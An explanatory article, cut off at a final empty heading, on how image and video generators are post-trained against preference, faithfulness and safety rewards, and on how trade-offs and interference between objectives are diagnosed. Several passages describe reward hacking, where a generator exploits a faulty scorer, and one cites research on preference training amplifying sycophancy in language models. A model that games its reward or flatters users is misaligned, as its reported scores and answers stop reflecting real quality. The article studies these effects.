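# Trade-offs between objectives in training image and video generators

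## How generators are trained against rewards and safety objectives

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image or video. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned images or videos, from which it learns what a wide range of things look like. Pretraining does not ensure that people will like an image, that it will contain the three cups specified in the prompt, or that a person's face will stay the same throughout a video. It also does not prevent the network from producing nude images of real people. Developers therefore train the network further toward some or all of these goals. The model before such a step is called the base model.

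Training a generator to do better on one objective can make it worse on another. For example, a generator that has become better at pleasing people may have become worse at drawing the right number of objects, and one that no longer draws nudity may draw clothed people less well. Understanding why this happens requires knowing how a generator works, how programs score its outputs, and how training uses those scores to change the network.

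### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. The flow version is the easier to write down, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set it out as follows. Take a training image $x_0$ and a sheet of random noise $x_1$ of the same size, and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, it starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until $t=0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that much of this research uses, takes 40 steps by default. Training and generation both use a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end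 of generation.

Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler amplifies the difference by a chosen factor. In *CANDOR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) found that raising this factor from 4.5 to 9 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium increased accuracy on object prompts from 0.671 to 0.690, but raising it to 13 reduced accuracy to 0.655.

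Early generation steps fix the coarse structure and later steps fill in the fine detail, a pattern that *Realiz3D* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained a small predictor to estimate the finished image's scores from the network's internal activations one fifth of the way through generation. On Stable Diffusion 2, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.99 for ImageReward, a preference scorer, but only 0.65 for a score of aesthetic appeal. The number and position of objects are thus largely settled while the image is still mostly noise, so a reward for correct counting has to change those early steps to have any effect.

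Video generators work in the same way on a latent that also has a time dimension. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models* that compressing time as well as space makes motion harder to control precisely in later training, and that small errors in single frames add up over a long clip. Many video models also accept a reference image, usually as the first frame, and have to animate it while preserving the likeness.

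### The scorers

Further training needs a reward, a number that a model or a program gives to an output and that training tries to raise.

A preference reward comes from people's choices. Annotators or users see two images for the same prompt and pick one, and a network learns to give the winner the higher score. Nearly all such networks rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) writes it for images, the probability that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ under prompt $c$ is

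$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two images with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c))$ over all the recorded votes. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 23 is meaningful only relative to other images' scores. It also assumes that an image's quality doesn't depend on which image it is compared with.

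*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest published effort of this kind. It used about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of two models blind. Older public scorers such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward apply the same idea to less data. The choice of scorer matters a good deal. In a test reported in *HPSv3++* (2026), twelve annotators compared images from two copies of one generator, trained identically except for the preference scorer. They preferred the copy trained with the newer scorer 77.5% of the time. That gap is wide, though the newer scorer's developers ran the test and it covered 100 prompts.

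Faithfulness scorers check whether an image matches its prompt. One kind runs an object detector and applies a rule. Liu and colleagues reward counting with $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For lettering, they read the text in the image and deduct for each wrong character. The other kind uses a list of questions. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, such as "is there a dog?" and "is the dog brown?". A vision-language model answers the questions for each image, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

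To score identity preservation, developers use a recognition network to convert the reference and generated images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and take the cosine of the angle between them. They use face-recognition networks for people and general image encoders for pets and objects. An exact copy of the reference photograph scores highest, regardless of what the subject is supposed to be doing in the prompt. Motion scores are based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between consecutive frames.

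### Turning a score into an update

If the scorer is a neural network, the most direct method is to treat it as one more layer at the end of the generator and backpropagate the score through the decoder and the denoising steps. This gives the change in each weight that would raise the score. ReFL and DRaFT, two methods from 2023, work this way. The method does not work when the scorer contains a step without a usable gradient, such as counting detected giraffes or wrong letters.

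Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models, needs only a numerical score for each image. The generator produces several images, called rollouts, for one prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Liu and colleagues first had to change the sampler, because a flow model follows a fixed path from a given starting noise and GRPO uses the probability of each step. They add a little noise at every step and correct the drift so that the distribution of images at each $t$ stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network sets, so its probability is easy to compute.

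Suppose the prompt asks for five apples and the four rollouts show one, two, three and four. The counting rule gives rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.224$, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. For every denoising step of every rollout, let $\rho$ be the probability of that step under the network as it now stands, divided by its probability under the network that produced the rollout. Training raises the average of

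$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

At the first update, all the ratios are 1. The steps that led to four apples become more probable with weight 1.34, those that led to three with weight 0.45, and the steps behind the other two pictures become less probable with the same weights. Clipping limits these changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a step from the four-apple picture once it is 20% more probable than before, and stops lowering the probability of a step from the one-apple picture once it is 20% less probable.

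No rollout got the count right, but the update still made two of them more likely because each rollout is compared only with others in its group. Every step in a rollout also gets the same advantage, whether it placed an apple or refined its texture. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce exactly the advantages above. According to Lee and colleagues, however, Flow-GRPO's code departs from the published formula and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which gives near-ties little weight.

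Lee and colleagues also found a case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. One proposed reward scores an image by how accurately the generator itself can remove noise from it. Among images for the same prompt, this score mostly tracked simplicity (its correlation with a measure of visual complexity was −0.75). A model they trained on this reward drew plainer pictures, and its score on object prompts fell from 0.687 to 0.474.

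The usual guard is a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving its output distribution away from the base model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In Flow-GRPO the two distributions at each step are bell curves of equal width, and the divergence reduces to

$$D_{\text{KL}} = k_t\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

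where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities that the trained model and the base model predict from the same noisy image, and $k_t$ is a positive factor that depends only on $t$, the step size and the amount of added noise. The objective subtracts this quantity times a weight $\beta$. When Liu and colleagues trained on the object-detector reward, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty. On unrelated prompts, however, a learned score of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. The price was longer training.

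DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, introduced, dispenses with step probabilities. It takes only the finished images and their rewards, adds fresh noise to each image, and returns to the velocity-prediction task of pretraining. A clipped version of the advantage first becomes a number between 0 and 1, $q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}(A,-1,1)$. The four apple pictures get 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. The loss for each picture is then

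$$q\,\lVert v^{+} - v\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert v^{-} - v\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the velocity that leads from this picture to the added noise, $v^{+} = (1-m)v_{\text{old}} + m v_\theta$ is a blend of the old network's prediction with the new one's, and $v^{-} = (1+m)v_{\text{old}} - m v_\theta$ is its mirror image on the far side of the old prediction. At the first update, when new and old still agree, the gradient with respect to the prediction is $2m(2q-1)(v_{\text{old}} - v)$. For $q$ above one half the network moves toward reproducing the picture, for $q$ below one half it moves away, and at exactly one half nothing happens. Zheng and colleagues found that training on the good pictures alone made the model collapse. With both kinds they reached 0.98 on the object-prompt test within 1,000 steps, where Flow-GRPO had needed over 5,000 for 0.95.

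Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scorer and trains on the recorded pairs. It rests on a piece of algebra. The model $\pi_\theta$ that best balances a reward against a KL penalty satisfies $r(x,c) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula makes that term cancel, and what remains is a loss on the generator itself. Diffusion models cannot compute $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ cheaply, so the image version uses denoising error in its place. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the trained model's squared error on a noised copy of $x$ and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the base model's. The loss is

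$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta(x_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)) - (e_\theta(x_l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\big]\Big),$$

with constants folded into $\beta$. It falls when the model improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. It also falls when the model gets worse at both, so long as the rejected one suffers more.

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) implements backpropagation, GRPO and DiffusionNFT in one codebase and shows that each update splits into a term that pulls toward a reference prediction and a term driven by the reward. Backpropagation worked best when the scorer was differentiable and the computation was manageable. In other cases, DiffusionNFT-style training generally needed few iterations. The paper tested generators that produce an image in a few steps, so the ranking of methods may not hold for 40-step models.

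### Safety interventions

Developers have four main ways to keep unsafe content out. Concept erasure changes the generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. Guidance during generation steers the denoising steps away from the concept without changing the weights. Refusal means checking the prompt or the finished image and returning nothing if the check fails. Training with a safety reward uses the training methods above, with a detector of unsafe content as one of the scorers. Each of the four can reduce benign utility, which is the quality and faithfulness of outputs for harmless prompts.

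### The metrics and their gaps

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained classifier turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures the distance between the two sets' feature means and covariances. A lower score is better. FID doesn't take prompts into account, so a generator that produced realistic dogs when asked for cats, and realistic cats when asked for dogs, could still score well. It also doesn't measure the quality of individual images.

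CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the image in CLIP, a network that maps text and pictures into one space. It detects a missing subject but is weak at judging counts, word order and which colour belongs to which object. Its scale varies between papers. Base models score around 0.28 in Lee and colleagues' tests and around 32 in Guo and colleagues'.

TIFA derives questions from the prompt, uses a vision model to answer them about each image, and counts the correct answers. It detects errors that CLIPScore misses, but it doesn't measure anything the questions leave out, including ugliness and unrequested objects. The vision model's mistakes also affect the score. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples where TIFA's scores differ from human ratings.

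The accuracies quoted so far come from GenEval, which tests how well models follow short prompts about objects. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) lists its six categories as single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position and the matching of colours to objects. An object detector checks each image, and the score is the average accuracy across categories. GenEval does not test style, beauty or long prompts. Its detector is also outdated. *EPIC* (2026) treats the benchmark as largely saturated and shows images that the detector failed but a newer vision model judged correct. *SANEval* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.030 between GenEval and human ratings over 500 images, and only 0.222 for the scorer it proposes instead. GenEval's verdicts on single images are therefore hard to trust, but an average over hundreds of prompts can still separate a good model from a bad one. Comparing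 scores across papers is also risky because the same model can have different starting scores. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts at 0.63 for Liu and colleagues, at 0.69 for Lee and colleagues, and at 0.24 for Zheng and colleagues, who switch guidance off.

Dynamic Degree is the share of generated videos that contain substantial motion, measured from optical flow. It counts camera shake as well as movement by the subject, and it does not measure whether the motion is plausible or wanted. It is mainly useful for detecting motion collapse, in which the amount of motion falls while the reward rises. Scores for smoothness and consistency between frames tend to hide this problem because a still picture does very well on them.

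Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unsafe or adversarial test prompts that still yield unsafe output, so a lower rate is safer. It depends on the test prompts and on the classifier that labels the output, and a low rate doesn't show that a generator would resist untested attacks. ASR also doesn't measure how a generator responds to harmless prompts, so one that returned grey static for every prompt would have an ASR of zero. For this reason, *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports TIFA and GenEval.

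## How one objective harms another, and how the harm is detected

Suppose a developer finds that a generator draws the wrong number of objects more often after training on a preference reward. This has three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

The loss may reflect a real trade-off, where no image the generator could produce for a prompt is best on both objectives because the one people like most leaves out something the prompt asked for. No training method can remove this kind of conflict, so somebody has to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other.

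An apparent trade-off may reflect a faulty scorer. If a preference network overrates glossy close-ups, training on it yields glossy close-ups that people don't actually prefer, which is reward hacking. A faulty faithfulness scorer can also show a drop in faithfulness that didn't happen. The remedy is a better scorer, because adjusting the balance between the objectives only hides the problem.

Harm to an objective may also come from interference between updates. A generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves skin texture can disturb the placement of objects, even though the generator could get both right in one picture. In that case, a different update would have improved the texture without disturbing the placement.

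A falling score looks the same in all three cases, and the causes can occur together. The causes are easier to tell apart if we know how training on one reward would affect another without interference.

### The covariance rule

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could set the probability of each possible image freely. The base model produces image $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Let $r_1$ be the reward used in training, say preference, and let $r_2$ be a score that plays no part in training, say faithfulness. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

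$$\mathbb{E}_q[r_1] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A large $\lambda$ means a weak penalty and a strong push toward high reward. The best distribution is

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r_1(x)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\lambda r_1(x)}.$$

The distribution $p_\lambda$ multiplies each image's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that $p_\lambda$ maximizes the objective by writing out the divergence, which turns the objective into $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda - \frac{1}{\lambda}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_\lambda)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q = p_\lambda$ and negative otherwise. The result is much older than its use in generators.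 Physicists know $p_\lambda$ as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it.

The mean of $r_2$ under this distribution is $\sum_x p(x)e^{\lambda r_1(x)}r_2(x)$ divided by $Z_\lambda$. Differentiating $e^{\lambda r_1}$ with respect to $\lambda$ brings down a factor of $r_1$, so the quotient rule gives

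$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_2] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_1 r_2] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_2] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(r_1, r_2).$$

The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Training on $r_1$ therefore lowers $r_2$ when the covariance is negative among the images the model currently produces. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity. The identity holds at every $\lambda$, but the covariance must be recomputed as the distribution changes.

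*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for how preference training changes the share of outputs with a yes-or-no property. The paper studies why language models agree with users' false beliefs more often after such training, but the algebra applies to any output. When the training strength $\lambda$ is small, the share changes by $\lambda$ times the share of outputs that have the property, times the share that lack it, times the difference in mean reward between the two groups. If nearly all of a generator's images for a prompt are faithful, this product is small, so weak training on preference can do little damage. The risk is in prompts where the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

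### A worked example

Suppose a generator can produce three images for a prompt. Image A is plain and shows everything described in the prompt. Image B is attractive and also complete. Image C is the most attractive but is missing one of the objects. For A, B and C respectively, the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the preference scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the faithfulness scores are 1, 1 and 0.

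| Reward used in training | $\lambda$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean preference | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Preference | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| Preference | 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Preference + 2 × faithfulness | 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Under the base model, the mean of the product of the two scores is 0.3, because only B scores on both. The covariance is $0.3 - 0.70 \times 0.80 = -0.26$, so faithfulness starts to fall at a rate of 0.26 per unit of $\lambda$. It then falls faster, and by $\lambda = 1$ the covariance is −0.34 and faithfulness has dropped by 0.33.

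The last row shows that the loss was avoidable. With faithfulness added at weight 2, the three images earn total rewards of 2, 3 and 2, so B gains at the expense of the other two, and average preference and average faithfulness both end above the base model's. Only a narrow range of weights has this effect. The faithful images have a mean preference of 0.375, which is 1.625 less than the unfaithful image C's preference of 2. A weight below 1.625 is too small to offset that gap, so faithfulness still falls at first. At a weight above about 2.35, preference falls instead. At $\lambda = 1$, a weight of 1 leaves faithfulness at 0.71, and a weight of 3 leaves preference at 0.69, just under where it began.

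This example contains a trade-off, since C is the best image for preference and the worst for faithfulness. But half of the base model's outputs are A, which is no more faithful than B and less attractive. As long as a model produces images like A, it can improve on both objectives. Improving one objective requires sacrificing the other only once the model produces just B and C. A drop in faithfulness after preference training is therefore poor evidence that the two objectives were incompatible.

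The same algebra applies to a faulty scorer. Let $r_1$ be the score and $r_2$ the quality it is supposed to measure. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) expresses the gain in true reward as the covariance, under the base distribution, between the true reward and the factor by which training reweights each output. Suppose half of the base model's images are good and score 1, 45% are poor and score 0, and 5% are poor but score 4 because of a fault in the scorer. Good images score higher on average, so the covariance of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is positive (0.15). At $\lambda = 0.2$ the share of good images has risen from 0.50 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 1$ it has dropped to 0.30, and most of the output consists of the images that the scorer wrongly scores 4. Shapira and colleagues warn of this reversal, in which rare outputs with extreme rewards come to dominate. Even if a short training run improves real quality,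 a longer one may not.

### Comparing with the base model

The covariance rule also leads to a test for interference. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-$N$ selection, in which the base model produces $N$ outputs and a scorer picks the highest. The change in any other score is again a covariance, but with a power of the output's reward rank in place of the exponential factor. In the example, choosing the more attractive of two images lowers faithfulness to 0.64, and choosing the best of four lowers it to 0.41. Interference cannot cause these drops, because selection doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can therefore select among the base model's images so that their mean preference score matches the trained model's, and then compare faithfulness. If the trained model's images are much less faithful than the selected ones, the extra loss probably came from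 the training updates. The match is only approximate, because selection and training weight the images somewhat differently.

Worse results on unrelated prompts are another sign of interference. When Liu and colleagues trained on object prompts without a KL penalty, image quality also fell on prompts unrelated to the reward. The covariance rule does not predict this drop because it treats each prompt separately, so training on counting should not affect the images generated for a prompt about a sunset.

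*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the version that Flow-GRPO had trained on object prompts, to see what the generator could do before training. Both models received the 553 GenEval prompts and the same 32 starting noises per prompt, with no randomness added during generation, so any difference between two images made from the same prompt and noise comes from training. The main measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ images is correct.

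For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the base model got 347 of 353 prompts right at least once in 32 tries. One image from the trained model was about as good as the best of 4 to 10 images from the base model. Training had mostly made the model succeed more often on prompts it could already get right, as the covariance rule would predict. On spatial relations, by contrast, the base model placed objects correctly in only 16% of its images, and on 31 of the 100 prompts it failed in all 32 tries. The trained model succeeded on those 31 prompts 93% of the time.

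A developer can test whether a trade-off is real by drawing many images from the base model and checking whether any of them scores well on both objectives. One such image shows that the objectives are compatible for that prompt, but finding none doesn't prove that they conflict. Zero successes in 32 tries only puts the success rate below about 9% with 95% confidence, and the spatial prompts show that training can make a kind of image common even if it never appeared in 32 samples.

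Zhang and Liu attribute the spatial gains to the shared weights. On the 31 prompts, the base model drew both objects in 28% of a larger sample of images but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model got the arrangement right 98% of the time. Many prompts had failed in the same way, so an update that fixed the layout for one prompt helped the others. To first order, a training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $c$ changes the log-probability of a denoising path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by

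$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau' \mid c')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $J(c)$ is the training objective on $c$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $c$ makes the path more likely, and if they point in opposing directions, it makes the path less likely. Interference is the harmful case of the same mechanism that produced the spatial gains.

In this comparison, the trained model lost very little on the trained skills. Its success rate fell by more than 0.1 on only one of the 553 prompts. Comparing results prompt by prompt is still worthwhile, because the average can rise while results on some prompts get much worse.

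The same experiment also revealed a fault in the scorer. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which GenEval's object detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. When Zhang and Liu accepted the teddy-bear label, every sampled image passed. Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty kept drawing toys. A version trained without the penalty learned to draw bears that the detector recognised, always in one pale style, and its colour score was higher (0.93 against 0.89). The detector's error on this prompt could therefore make the penalty appear to reduce faithfulness.

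### Scores held out from training

The usual test for a faulty reward is to rescore finished images with a different scorer or show them to people. If the training reward rises while independent measures of the same quality stall or fall, the scorer is probably faulty. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tracks such measures throughout training. It also compares two methods at points where they have reached about the same reward, because a method that has trained less will usually show less damage. In those runs, Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like patterns that came and went as training continued, so a test of the final model alone could have missed them.

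In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, text accuracy and GenEval, and kept three other scorers for testing. The trained model matched or beat the base model on all three held-out scores. On PickScore, one of the training rewards, it ended at 21.53.

Whether that is a loss depends on the baseline. The base model's PickScore is 22.34 with classifier-free guidance and 20.51 without it. The training method works without guidance, so PickScore improved from the 20.51 at which training began. But a user who would otherwise run the base model with guidance gets a lower score. Both comparisons are valid, and reporting only one can make the same model look improved or damaged.

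Held-out scores have a weakness of their own. ImageReward and PickScore both learn from people's choices between images, so they may share blind spots, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a fresh group of human judges. (For concept erasure, developers also measure how far the embeddings of harmless concepts have moved.)

### Disagreement between advantages

During GRPO training, a developer can detect conflicts between rewards with little extra computation by checking whether a rollout's advantages, one for each reward, have the same sign. If an image scores above its group's average for preference but below it for faithfulness, the preference reward pushes the image's probability up and the faithfulness reward pushes it down.

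*From Competition to Synergy* (2025) applies this check to training that rewards both likeness to a subject and faithfulness to the prompt. Across 300 groups of 12 images, the two rewards gave conflicting signals for about 50.2% of the images in a typical group. The two advantages then added up to close to zero. An image that ignored the prompt received a combined advantage of 0.10, and one that lost the subject's identity received 0.08, so training slightly encouraged both failures.

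The 50.2% figure shows that the rewards often fail to reinforce each other, but not that they are opposed. Two unrelated rewards would also disagree on half of the images if each scored half of them above the average.

A better summary is the average product of the two advantages over a group. Because advantages are standardised, this average is the correlation between the two rewards among the current model's images, and it has the same sign as the covariance in the rule above. In the worked example, the correlation is −0.83 under the base model, a clear warning of the coming loss. A group of 12 or 24 images gives only a rough estimate, so the results need averaging over many prompts. This measure also cannot detect interference, because it uses only the images' scores and not the network's weights.

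### The cosine between gradients

Detecting interference means looking at the updates. The gradient of an objective is a list with one number per weight, and it points in the direction that raises the objective fastest. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two objectives, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_1$ changes the second objective by about $\eta\,g_1 \cdot g_2$. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine,

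$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative.

Zhao and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of their five rewards on the same images. In 80% of the mini-batches they examined, the update from the weighted sum had a negative cosine with at least one reward's gradient, so the step worked against a reward it was supposed to raise. They attribute this to "specialist samples". For example, a picture of a cat without lettering provides no useful signal for a text-accuracy reward, and its score on that reward dilutes the useful scores in the sum.

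Gradient cosines from different training methods are not comparable. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) explains why for language models. In supervised training, which imitates given examples, the gradient is an average over examples. If all the examples' gradients share one large component, the average retains it, and the cosine between any two tasks' gradients is far from zero. If the rest of each gradient is a tenth as large as the shared component, the cosine is at least 0.65 in absolute value. In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero, so the shared component cancels and only the differences between rollouts remain. A low cosine under GRPO may therefore mean only that the shared component has cancelled.

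A negative cosine between two gradients also does not prove a real trade-off. Some small step improves both objectives unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.7, for example, such steps exist, although following the sum of the gradients may make one objective worse.

### Projecting out the conflict

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, looks for such a step by removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

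$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_2$, and treats $g_2$ in the same way. It then adds the results. When the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients alone.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is $g_1 = (4, 0)$ for preference and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ for faithfulness. Their dot product is −4 and their cosine is −0.71. The plain sum is $(3, 1)$. A step of size $\eta$ along this sum raises preference by $12\eta$ but lowers faithfulness by $2\eta$, because the preference gradient is longer.

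For the projection of $g_1$, $\lVert g_2\rVert^2 = 2$, so $g_1' = (4,0) + 2\,(-1,1) = (2, 2)$. Projecting $g_2$ in the same way, $\lVert g_1\rVert^2 = 16$, so $g_2' = (-1,1) + \tfrac14(4,0) = (0, 1)$. Their sum is $(2, 3)$, and a step along it raises preference by $8\eta$ and faithfulness by $\eta$. Preference gains a third less than it did without the projection.

Developers can also protect only one objective. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training agents that operate phone apps, which leaves the GRPO gradient unchanged and projects only the supervised gradient. If faithfulness is the protected objective in the example, the step becomes $(2,2) + (-1,1) = (1,3)$. Preference gains $4\eta$ and faithfulness gains $2\eta$.

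Conflict between gradients does no harm by itself, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If the goal is the sum of the two objectives, the sum of the gradients is the correct direction, and in the example it gains $10\eta$ in total, against $9\eta$ after projection. Projection helps with the sum when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the objectives curve sharply. With sharp curvature, a step of ordinary size improves the dominant objective less, and harms the other more, than their slopes indicate. Someone who cares about each objective separately may still prefer the projected step.

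If two objectives' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad's projection reduces both to zero and training stops, possibly at a poor compromise. Yu and colleagues' main convergence proof covers two objectives with convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. With three or more objectives, the result depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad picks at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse. According to the same paper, even with convex losses PCGrad is only guaranteed to reach a point where no small step improves every objective. Many such points can exist, with very different balances between the objectives.

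### Protecting the preferred image in DPO

The same geometry explains how the DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images in a pair. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the gap between the two denoising errors widened as intended, but both errors grew, and longer training produced oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

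Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images. Training tries to lower the first error and raise the second. Fu and colleagues multiply the rejected image's gradient by a factor $s$, so the weights move by $-\eta\,(g_w - s\,g_l)$. To first order, the error on the preferred image then changes by

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - s\,g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

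If the dot product is zero or negative, the error falls for any $s$. The danger comes when the two gradients are aligned, because pushing up the error on the rejected image then pushes up the error on the preferred one too. (In PCGrad aligned gradients are harmless, since training wants to improve both objectives. Here it wants one error to rise.) Fu and colleagues therefore set

$$s = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

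whenever the dot product is positive, with $s$ limited to at most 1. The constant $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin.

If $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, ordinary DPO, with $s = 1$, raises the error on the preferred image by $\eta$. Setting $\mu = 0$ reduces $s$ to 0.5 and leaves that error unchanged. Setting $\mu = 0.6$ reduces $s$ to 0.2, and the error falls by $0.6\eta$. However, the error on the rejected image then falls by $\eta$, so the gap between the two errors shrinks. Fu and colleagues advise lowering $\mu$ if the gap stops growing.

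Dot products over all the weights take a lot of computation, so the method takes gradients with respect to the network's output, the predicted noise. This shortcut changed the scores very little and reduced the time per training step from 314 to 184 seconds. It also weakens the guarantee, because $\mu$ has to cover the difference between the two calculations as well as any curvature the first-order formula leaves out.

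On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised the ImageReward score of a DPO-trained model from 0.17 to 0.62 and slightly raised its CLIPScore. Ordinary supervised training on the preferred images alone reached a slightly higher ImageReward score, 0.66. The safety margin in the safeguarded run was 0.9, which removes most of the rejected images' influence whenever the gradients align, so it is unsurprising that the two scores are close.

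The evidence for the safeguard is stronger on the larger SDXL model. Supervised training lowered ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.85, while DPO raised it to 1.02 and the safeguarded version raised it to 1.03, a small gain over ordinary DPO. Fu and colleagues used automatic scorers for these comparisons, several of which were trained on the same kind of human votes as the training data.

### Harm without gradient conflict

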